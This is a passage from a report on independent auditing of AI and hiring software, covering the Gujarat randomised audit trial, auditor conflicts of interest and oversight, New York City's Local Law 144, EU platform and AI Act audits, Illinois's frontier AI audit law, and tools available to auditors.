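| Action after the audit | HireVue controlled access to the report and quoted it selectively | The researchers named the companies and two more audits followed |

ORCAA could talk to the people who ran the software, while the Gender Shades researchers could decide what to test and what to say about it. An audit may have neither advantage. Raji and colleagues warn that if a company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little afterwards, the result may be no different in practice from an internal audit. Their example is Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, which helped frame the auditors' questions in what the auditors called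 a "cooperative audit". A contract also restricted what the auditors could share.

### The pollution-audit trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plants chose and paid their auditors, under rules that otherwise looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

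Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to audits by private firms, and randomly placed 233 of them in the new system for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
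2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

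Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took readings at plants in the old system. They found 59 percent of the plants above the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the old system's auditors had put only 7 percent above it. The auditors had reported a suspicious number of plants as just under the limit.

| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
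|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the trial.

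Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of its actions over readings above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of those over readings less than one and a half times the limit. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

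The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers had no randomly chosen comparison group without the bonus. They tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its rules, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

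### How far the result carries over to software

Like pollution auditors in Gujarat, software auditors who want repeat business have a reason to please their clients. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, but caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. For software, much depends on what the auditor measures.

Re-checks work well for pollution because a second team can sample the same pipe with the same equipment. They would also work for an impact ratio, since two auditors with the same hiring records should get the same number. They would work less well for open-ended tests of a general-purpose model, where two honest teams may find different faults. A bonus for matching the second team could encourage both to run only the most predictable tests. The regulator would also need a preserved copy of the system, because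 the developer might change the system between the audit and the re-check.

The chance that a dishonest auditor is re-checked also depends on the number of audits. If every report has an independent 20 percent chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies ten reports will face at least one re-check 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). For an auditor with only two clients, the figure is 36 percent. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms for its 473 plants, but only a few developers make the most capable models, and few teams can evaluate them. A regulator would have to re-check most of those audits and would have few auditors to assign at random. The Gujarat system is better suited to employers that use hiring software, because there are far more of them.

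Auditors also need time to learn a large developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when, as in financial auditing, they first have to get to know the client.

In the trial, the audit rules already specified the pollutants to measure and the form of the report, so the scope was settled in advance. Even a randomly assigned auditor could have produced a narrow audit of HireVue if the company had still chosen which use to examine.

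The plants cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. Honest audits of hiring tools would give regulators better information, but employers would have less reason to act on the findings if they faced no penalty.

### Payment, rotation and inspection in other fields

Most other evidence comes from comparisons of existing audits, which are weaker than a randomised trial because clients and auditors choose each other. Much of it is still consistent with the Gujarat results. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that car owners favour lenient emissions testers and drop those that fail their cars. Duflo and colleagues describe a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

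Selling other services to a client adds to the pressure on an auditor. The energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion before it collapsed, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. In research that Raji and colleagues review, financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed likely to buy other services from them later. Another study found no such effect on the reports that accounting firms write for companies facing a takeover. The danger may depend on the kind of report, but an AI auditor that also sells consulting to its client should at least disclose how much it sells.

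Familiarity can make auditors lenient too. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. Rotating auditors is the obvious remedy, but it loses knowledge of the client, and a new auditor picked by the client has the same reason to please it as the old one. A study of American financial audits found few benefits from changing the partner in charge, although companies corrected more past accounts in the two years after a change. Gujarat's three-year limit had not kept its auditors honest either.

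An audit can be reliable even when the client pays for it. A firm with a valuable reputation may lose more from a scandal than it gains from one lenient report, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more, even in Gujarat. But they doubt that reputation is enough by itself, because America's highly concentrated markets for audits and ratings have had serious failures.

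Supervising auditors also seems to improve their work. Raji and colleagues report that accounting firms that the American audit regulator could inspect did better work than firms it could not. The firms it could not inspect were mostly abroad, so inspection may not explain the whole difference. Another study found that inspections improved audit quality partly by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

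### Public inspectors, firms, non-profits and academics

A government can avoid having auditors paid by the companies they audit by doing the audits itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit systems, most of them American, to determine when governments should do this. Public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, and where auditors needed sensitive information or costly tests. Public inspectors are therefore heavily involved in aviation and nuclear security, while private firms test most radio equipment.

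| Auditor | Independence | Skill | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public inspectors | High, unless politics or the hope of an industry job interferes | Good if the government invests, but rare skills are hard to hire | Slow to expand | Public money or a charge on the industry |
| Accredited firms that the company picks | Weak, because they want to be hired again | Wide range of specialists | Quick to expand with demand | Fees from the company |
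| Non-profit evaluators | No fee to protect in some cases, but they may need an invitation | Deep in a few subjects | Weeks to months, with small teams | Mostly grants |
| Academics | Free to choose their questions, though some have industry ties | Strong on method, less so on a company's internal workings | Often slow, because of publication | Salaries and grants |

The first two rows mostly follow Stein and colleagues. They do not rate non-profits or academics separately, so the other two rows are based on a rough judgement from audits such as METR's and Gender Shades. METR published its report on four companies' internal models about two months after testing ended, while Gender Shades appeared about nine months after its tests.

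Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that look for severe risks and need access to a model's internals. Private firms could handle more routine work, such as checks of governance or security, under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. As a middle course, a regulator could appoint private auditors from a pool, as in the Gujarat trial. This keeps the specialists but stops clients from choosing their own auditors, although arranging the appointments may cause delays.

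The study describes who audits what but does not measure whether the audits work, so aviation's use of public inspectors is not in itself evidence that AI should have them. Some of the measures are also crude. For instance, the researchers counted Google News results to judge how much the public cares about an industry's risks.

Independent inspectors can still be unreliable. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made food inspectors more consistent. In another study they cite, patients at 205 English hospitals rated the wards as cleaner during inspection periods. Surprise visits can give hospitals less chance to prepare.

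### An oversight board for auditors

Raji and colleagues propose a national board to supervise AI auditors, either inside a public agency or as a separate institution. The board would set standards for audits and decide which auditors could see confidential data. It could require companies to rotate auditors, ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, and discipline those who broke the rules. The board or a regulator could also choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund. Raji and colleagues want every audit to produce a report, with at least a summary in a register that the public or approved users could search.

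One proposed model for supervising algorithm auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. It decides which firms may audit companies listed on American stock markets, inspects their work and can fine them. If a firm corrects a weakness in its quality controls within 12 months, the board keeps the criticism private. This gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, but investors may never learn about them.

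Under the accounting board's model, listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, which leaves in place the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial removed. An AI board that copied the model exactly would catch some bad audits afterward, but auditors would still compete to please their clients. A common fund would address the conflict more directly, though companies would probably resist paying for auditors they could not choose.

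The accounting regulator's recent history also shows that supervision can weaken. The regulator has proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported plans to close the office that represents investors. But the board has since set up five specialist units to investigate misconduct, as *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) reported in November. An AI board would be exposed to similar changes of leadership and policy, so its most important rules would be safer in a statute than in its own regulations.

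### What ISO/IEC 42006 checks

AI auditing has no such board, but it now has an international standard for one kind of auditor. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 for bodies that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures that govern an organisation's use of AI. These certification bodies audit their clients against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and an accreditation body can use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess the certification bodies.

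*BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from Britain's standards body, BSI, explains that certification in this field is a new market and its auditors need specific skills. The 31-page standard covers conflicts of interest, the knowledge auditors need, how much time an audit should take, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. Rules on audit time are useful in a new market because a certifier could otherwise win clients by offering a cheap, hurried audit.

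A certificate of this kind covers the organisation's procedures. A hiring-software company could have clear responsibilities, good records and a sound complaints process, and still sell a tool that selects too few women. Someone has to test the tool to find that out. ISO says the standard can form part of wider schemes that certify products, so a buyer should check whether a company's certificate covers the product or only the procedures. The certification body still works for the client, so the standard manages the conflict of interest without removing it.

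### Should auditors need accreditation?

The case for accrediting auditors rests partly on the value of training. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which better-trained teams found significantly more violations at suppliers. Agreed standards can also make it harder for a company to shop around for the most lenient auditor. Accreditation also lets a supervisor penalize auditors by withdrawing it. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can withdraw accreditation from an auditor who approved a food supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness. An AI auditor could likewise lose access to confidential data for selling it to a competitor or storing it carelessly.

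Entry requirements do not always raise quality, though. Several studies found that changing the licensing rules for American accountants made no meaningful difference to their quality, and stricter rules for dentists did not improve patients' teeth. Licensing also tends to reduce the number of people who can offer a service, which would be a serious problem in a field that already has too few auditors. Very detailed standards can lead auditors to follow a checklist and stop thinking about unusual cases.

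Journalists and small groups would have the most trouble qualifying as auditors. A newsroom that investigates one algorithm a year can't easily pay for a certificate, special insurance and a secure data centre. Even a cheap scheme could exclude it if it required a degree or years of audit experience. The people who write the entry rules are also likely to come from established firms, which would benefit from fewer competitors. If ProPublica had needed a licence to analyse COMPAS, or consumer groups had needed one to compare Instacart's prices, the public might not have learned what they found.

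Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional organisation to a government licence, and want it open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. They argue that academics alone might favour questions new enough to publish over those that matter most to the people affected. But a small newsroom would still be excluded if it couldn't afford to meet the requirements.

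The rules could instead depend on what the auditor wants to do. Anyone could test a public product and publish the result, as they can now, subject to the ordinary law. Auditors who wanted confidential records would have to show they could keep them safe, which small groups could do by working on a secure system that the regulator provides. Only auditors whose reports satisfy a legal requirement would need full accreditation, since companies, courts and customers rely on those reports without repeating the audit.

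## What laws that require audits have produced

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). In the European Union, the first yearly audits of large platforms appeared in late 2024. In 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require audits of the most advanced AI models, but companies need not begin them until 2028. New York therefore has the longest record of how such laws work in practice.

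### New York City's hiring-tool law

Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in New York City. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for another kind of assessment, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer must offer one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting.

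The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the ratio compares selection rates. If the tool gives them scores, the auditor compares scoring rates:

scoring rate = people in the group who scored above the whole sample's median ÷ people in the group who received a score

A ratio calculated at the median may not describe the tool as an employer uses it, because the choice of cut-off can change or even reverse a gap between groups. An employer that interviews only the top 5 percent of applicants, for example, uses a cut-off far above the median.

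The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The required audit does not cover age or disability.

Employers usually lease these tools, but the law gives the vendors no duties. It also leaves employers to decide whether their tools are covered. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer does any of these things with its output:

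- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgment

Two employers can rank applicants with the same model, and the law may require only one of them to get an audit. The law does not cover an employer whose recruiters give the ranking no more weight than they give an applicant's experience, and applicants cannot check how much weight recruiters really give it.

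### Why so few audits appeared

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might, for up to 30 minutes each. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and found two more reports by writing to the employers. In total, 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York, 14 had posted reports and 12 had posted notices. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for shops or warehouses.

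These figures do not give a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 used a covered tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for a missing document, which have different legal consequences.

| Why an outsider finds no audit or notice | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It has not heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
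| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post | Not by doing that |
| It posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, since the law requires a "clear and conspicuous" place |

Of the 26 companies that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some employers avoided the law legitimately. One told the researchers that it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers had shied away from the tools altogether.

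Some employers also appear to have hidden their results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish the results. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. One employer took its report down before the Cornell search began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not reply to the researchers' inquiry and may simply have stopped using the tool.

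An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason not to publish it. The fine for withholding the result, at $1,500 a day, comes to $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

### What the published audits contain

Researchers from the ACLU and several universities later collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the 44 reports they found, which contain 116 audits. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500 list of America's largest companies.

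In this larger collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The Cornell study's figure, nine low ratios out of 386, is a share of individual ratios rather than of audits, and its reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had a 2.3 percent chance of being low, independently of the others, about half of all reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. This calculation shows only that both findings can be right, because the ratios within a report are related and the two samples differ.

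Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has A known applicants, of whom S were selected, and x applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

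lowest rate = S ÷ (A + x)

highest rate = (S + x) ÷ (A + x)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 known Black applicants and half of the applicants in the most selected group. The published ratio of the two rates is 0.90. If 20 more applicants gave no race, the rate for Black applicants could be as low as 45 ÷ 120, if all 20 were Black and none were selected, or as high as 65 ÷ 120, if all 20 were Black and all were selected. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.08.

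Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

Some audits revealed almost nothing about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that seemed to share results from the same analyses. Pooling may explain this, but a reader could not tell how any one of these companies treated its applicants.

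The law also lets auditors use test data when real data are too scarce. One in six reports used test data, and in at least one of them the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores contained no information about the tool.

Vendors nonetheless made broad claims. One wrote that its bias audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

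### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and mostly waits for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

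The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, such as with the auditor's independence, the data or where the company had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these, and several could belong to one company. The comparison also leaves out employers that use a covered tool and publish nothing, who may be the worst offenders.

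The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included better training, checks on whether employers renew their audits, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to look for violations beyond those reported to it. Without that research, the department cannot tell whether complaints are rare because violations are rare or because applicants do not know that software has rejected them.

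Sources disagree about whether the department may investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no such power, while Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found it has the power but rarely uses it. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which would gain from stricter enforcement and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

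The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In a speech described in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine said he would emphasise enforcing existing laws. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It reports that algorithmic decisions are among Levine's priorities and that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. A lack of resources is therefore a weaker excuse for the department than it was in 2025.

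The New York City Council has not closed the gaps in the law itself. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees.

### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires a yearly outside audit of the same large platforms and search engines that must give researchers data under Article 40. The platform chooses and pays the audit firm, which depends on it for the next year's contract even though the Act restricts their relationship. The firm may not sell related non-audit services to the platform in the year before or after the audit, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

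After an unfavourable report, the platform has one month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. The report also goes to the European Commission, which can start an enforcement case.

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors had tested three legal duties, using four public reports from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. Both firms followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checks other than financial audits. Under this standard, auditors inspect records, interview managers, watch staff carry out procedures and repeat some of them themselves.

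| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to find | Could not get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that the platform sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users stated | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because of an open Commission case |
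| Show no advertising based on sensitive data, such as health or political views | Confirmed that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on a contract that made someone else responsible for the data | Tested whether the platform blocked advertisements with banned keywords |

A 13-year-old who tells Instagram she is 19 can still receive advertising based on her behaviour, and the platform would pass the test EY used. Likewise, blocking the word "diabetes" does not stop a system from inferring that someone has the disease and choosing advertisements to match.

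The pattern in the conclusions is more worrying than any single test. KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion where it admitted that it lacked evidence. The auditors of YouTube and Meta gave positive ones despite similar difficulties. If this continues, a platform would do better to hire a firm that does not mention its doubts. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were also nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the two services work differently.

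The firms have a reasonable defence, and Solarova and colleagues concede much of it. The Commission's audit rules require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence but do not define how much is enough, so auditors must use their judgment. An audit also has to cover matters that simulated accounts cannot test, such as security, content policies and who is responsible for what inside the company. The researchers read only the public versions of the audit reports, and the confidential ones may describe more technical work. They had also run simulated-account studies themselves, and they acknowledge that such studies can be artificial and hard to replicate.

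The test they propose for the rule on advertising to minors could wrongly fail or wrongly pass a platform. An auditor would run automated accounts for 20 days, some posing as teenagers and some as young adults with the same interests, and count the advertisements that matched those interests. If the teenage accounts did not receive significantly fewer, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors. But a small study can easily miss a real difference, so a platform could fail only because the auditor ran too few accounts. A platform could also pass by profiling teenagers a little less than adults, although the law forbids profiling minors at all.

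An auditor could make a better comparison by giving two groups of teenage accounts different viewing histories, then showing both the same videos and recording the advertisements. If the accounts that had watched gaming videos received more advertisements for games, the platform would probably be using their past behaviour.

### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires an assessment before a company sells a "high-risk" system, a category that includes software for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Under Article 43, most developers do this assessment themselves. They check their quality procedures and technical records against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration that the system complies, and register the system in an EU database. An outside body approved by a national authority must assess some biometric systems if the developer has not fully applied official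 European standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often require an outside assessment.

The same hiring tool would therefore need an outside auditor in New York but usually not in Paris. The New York audit covers only sex and race, while the European self-assessment must also cover data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The developer does not have to publish its technical file, so outsiders will struggle to judge how thorough the self-assessment was.

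The Act originally applied these duties to hiring tools from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Illinois, California and Virginia

The Illinois House passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. California and New York already had transparency and safety rules for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to add a yearly outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act applies to developers that build the most advanced models and have revenue above $500 million (MS Law Group, *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*).

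Each of these developers has to publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models and manages its own use of them. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, it must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the framework requirements, according to Wilson Sonsini. The company writes the framework itself, so the value of the audit will depend largely on how far auditors can criticise the framework's contents. If they only check that the company followed it, a developer with vague commitments could pass as easily as the DNA laboratories that met their standard.

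The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and neither party may have a financial interest in the other (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Accountants have such standards, but evaluators of advanced AI are still writing theirs. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must have appropriate experience and access to all necessary materials, and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The developer still picks the auditor, but the auditor's right of access is stronger than METR's was in the Hugging Face inquiry, where OpenAI decided which records to hand over.

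Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a "high-level summary". Outsiders may struggle to get more, because the law exempts some related information from the state's freedom-of-information act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

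Lawmakers revised the audit rules late in the process. The X Radio reports that amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of trade secrets after Senate Republicans, a state agency, the group Secure AI and Anthropic, a company the law is likely to cover, raised concerns. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. The delay gives auditors time to hire staff and agree on methods, but developers could release several more generations of models before the first report.

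California and Virginia have begun with the auditors instead. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two complementary California laws from 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards for "independent verification organizations", firms that would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. The coalition supports such laws, and its staff testified for the California bills.

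California's definition of an audit will determine whether journalists and academics have to register. If the definition covers only paid work for clients, they could continue their audits without registering. The register will not by itself produce any audits, since no California law yet requires developers to hire these auditors.

Virginia's HB 797 is more tentative. It directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, so legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. DLA Piper, which cites the measure as SB 384, says the commission's task is to judge whether a licensing system is feasible and what effects it would have.

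### Federal proposals

No federal law yet requires such audits. Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act". It would have the federal government license and supervise verification organisations, and would require developers of the largest models to hire them. It was still a draft for comment when DLA Piper described it in July 2026. A federal licence could prevent states from setting conflicting standards for auditors, but developers would still choose their own auditors from among the licensed firms.

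The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys federal and state bills, executive actions, and industry plans. It cautions that experts still find it hard to build evaluations that measure what they are meant to. For now, developers' main national commitment to outside audits is the voluntary White House agreement.

### How the requirements compare

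| Law | Who is covered | Who does the audit | What becomes public | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use covered hiring tools | An independent auditor the employer hires | A summary with impact ratios | Nothing under this law, but others may use the figures in a discrimination case |
| Article 37 of the Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly EU users | A firm the platform hires | The report, without its confidential parts | The platform must respond, and the Commission may investigate and fine it |
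| EU AI Act | Developers of high-risk systems | Usually the developer, sometimes an approved outside body | A declaration and a database entry | The developer must fix the system before selling it |
| Illinois's safety act | Developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million | A third party the developer hires | A high-level summary | The attorney general may seek penalties if the developer broke the law |

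Under the New York and Illinois laws and the EU's rules for platform audits, companies choose their own auditors, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. None of these laws provides for auditors to be randomly assigned, paid from a common fund or subject to surprise re-checks.

The New York law produces the most useful numbers, but it attaches no consequence to them, and employers control whether anyone sees them. If employers had to send every audit to the city, bad results would be harder to hide. The department could then compare the filings with vendors' customer lists to look for employers that had filed nothing.

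Penalties also vary widely. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, Illinois's maximum of $3 million per violation is 0.6 percent of that revenue. Under the Digital Services Act's 6 percent limit, the same company could be fined $30 million. For a developer that earns tens of billions of dollars a year, a $3 million penalty would matter mainly for the publicity, unless the attorney general could prove many separate violations.

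## Tools, records and money for independent auditors

New York City keeps no register of hiring-tool audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them, separately from the Cornell students' earlier search. Independent auditors do a lot of work like this before and after testing. They have to find out that a system exists, get usable data about it, and persuade someone to act on the result.

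### Which audit tools exist

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, surveyed the tools available for this work. They counted as a tool anything auditors use, from software to checklists and statements of principle. In August 2022 they listed 148 tools mentioned in sources such as audit studies, news articles and legal files. They then searched Google and the code-sharing site GitHub, and by September 2023 had 390. They also interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations, starting with their professional contacts.

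| Stage of an audit | Tools found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding harms and targets | 43 | AI Incident Database |
| Setting standards | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Getting data through the company | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Collecting data independently | 42 | Selenium, which automates a web browser |
| Measuring performance | 116 | Fairlearn, which measures fairness |
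| Communicating results | 2 | Google's FACETS, which displays datasets |
| Pressing for change | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

(The counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages.)

The largest group, the 184 tools for setting standards, is less useful than its size suggests. Seventy-five are statements of principle, and only 8 percent of the group include code or data. Some interviewees found such material too vague to apply. The tools for measuring performance mostly cover accuracy, fairness and explanations of a model's behaviour, and only two support qualitative analysis. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop talk based on the same research, adds that evaluation tools often work in only one language.

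Interviewees had the most trouble with data. Companies built three quarters of the tools for getting data through official channels, and auditors often had to tell the company in advance what they were investigating. Journalists preferred to write their own scrapers, but one said these "break all the time". A government auditor estimated that 90 percent of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant. Ojewale and colleagues found no tool designed to clean audit data and no public registry where auditors could post their reports.

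The survey covers mainly English-language tools from Western organisations, and the number of tools for a task does not show whether auditors need more. An auditor can publicise a finding with an ordinary press release, so having only two communication tools may matter little. Since 2023, AI coding tools have made scrapers easier to write and repair, though websites can still block them.

### Choosing targets from incident reports

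Incident databases can show auditors where systems have already hurt people. But public databases, such as the AI Incident Database, contain only what someone has published or volunteered, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Developers can keep fuller records of their own failures, but outsiders cannot see those records.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six conditions that a harm must meet to enter a public database:

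1. The harm is detectable.
2. Someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. A record of it survives.
4. The record reaches someone who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The case fits the database's definition of an incident.

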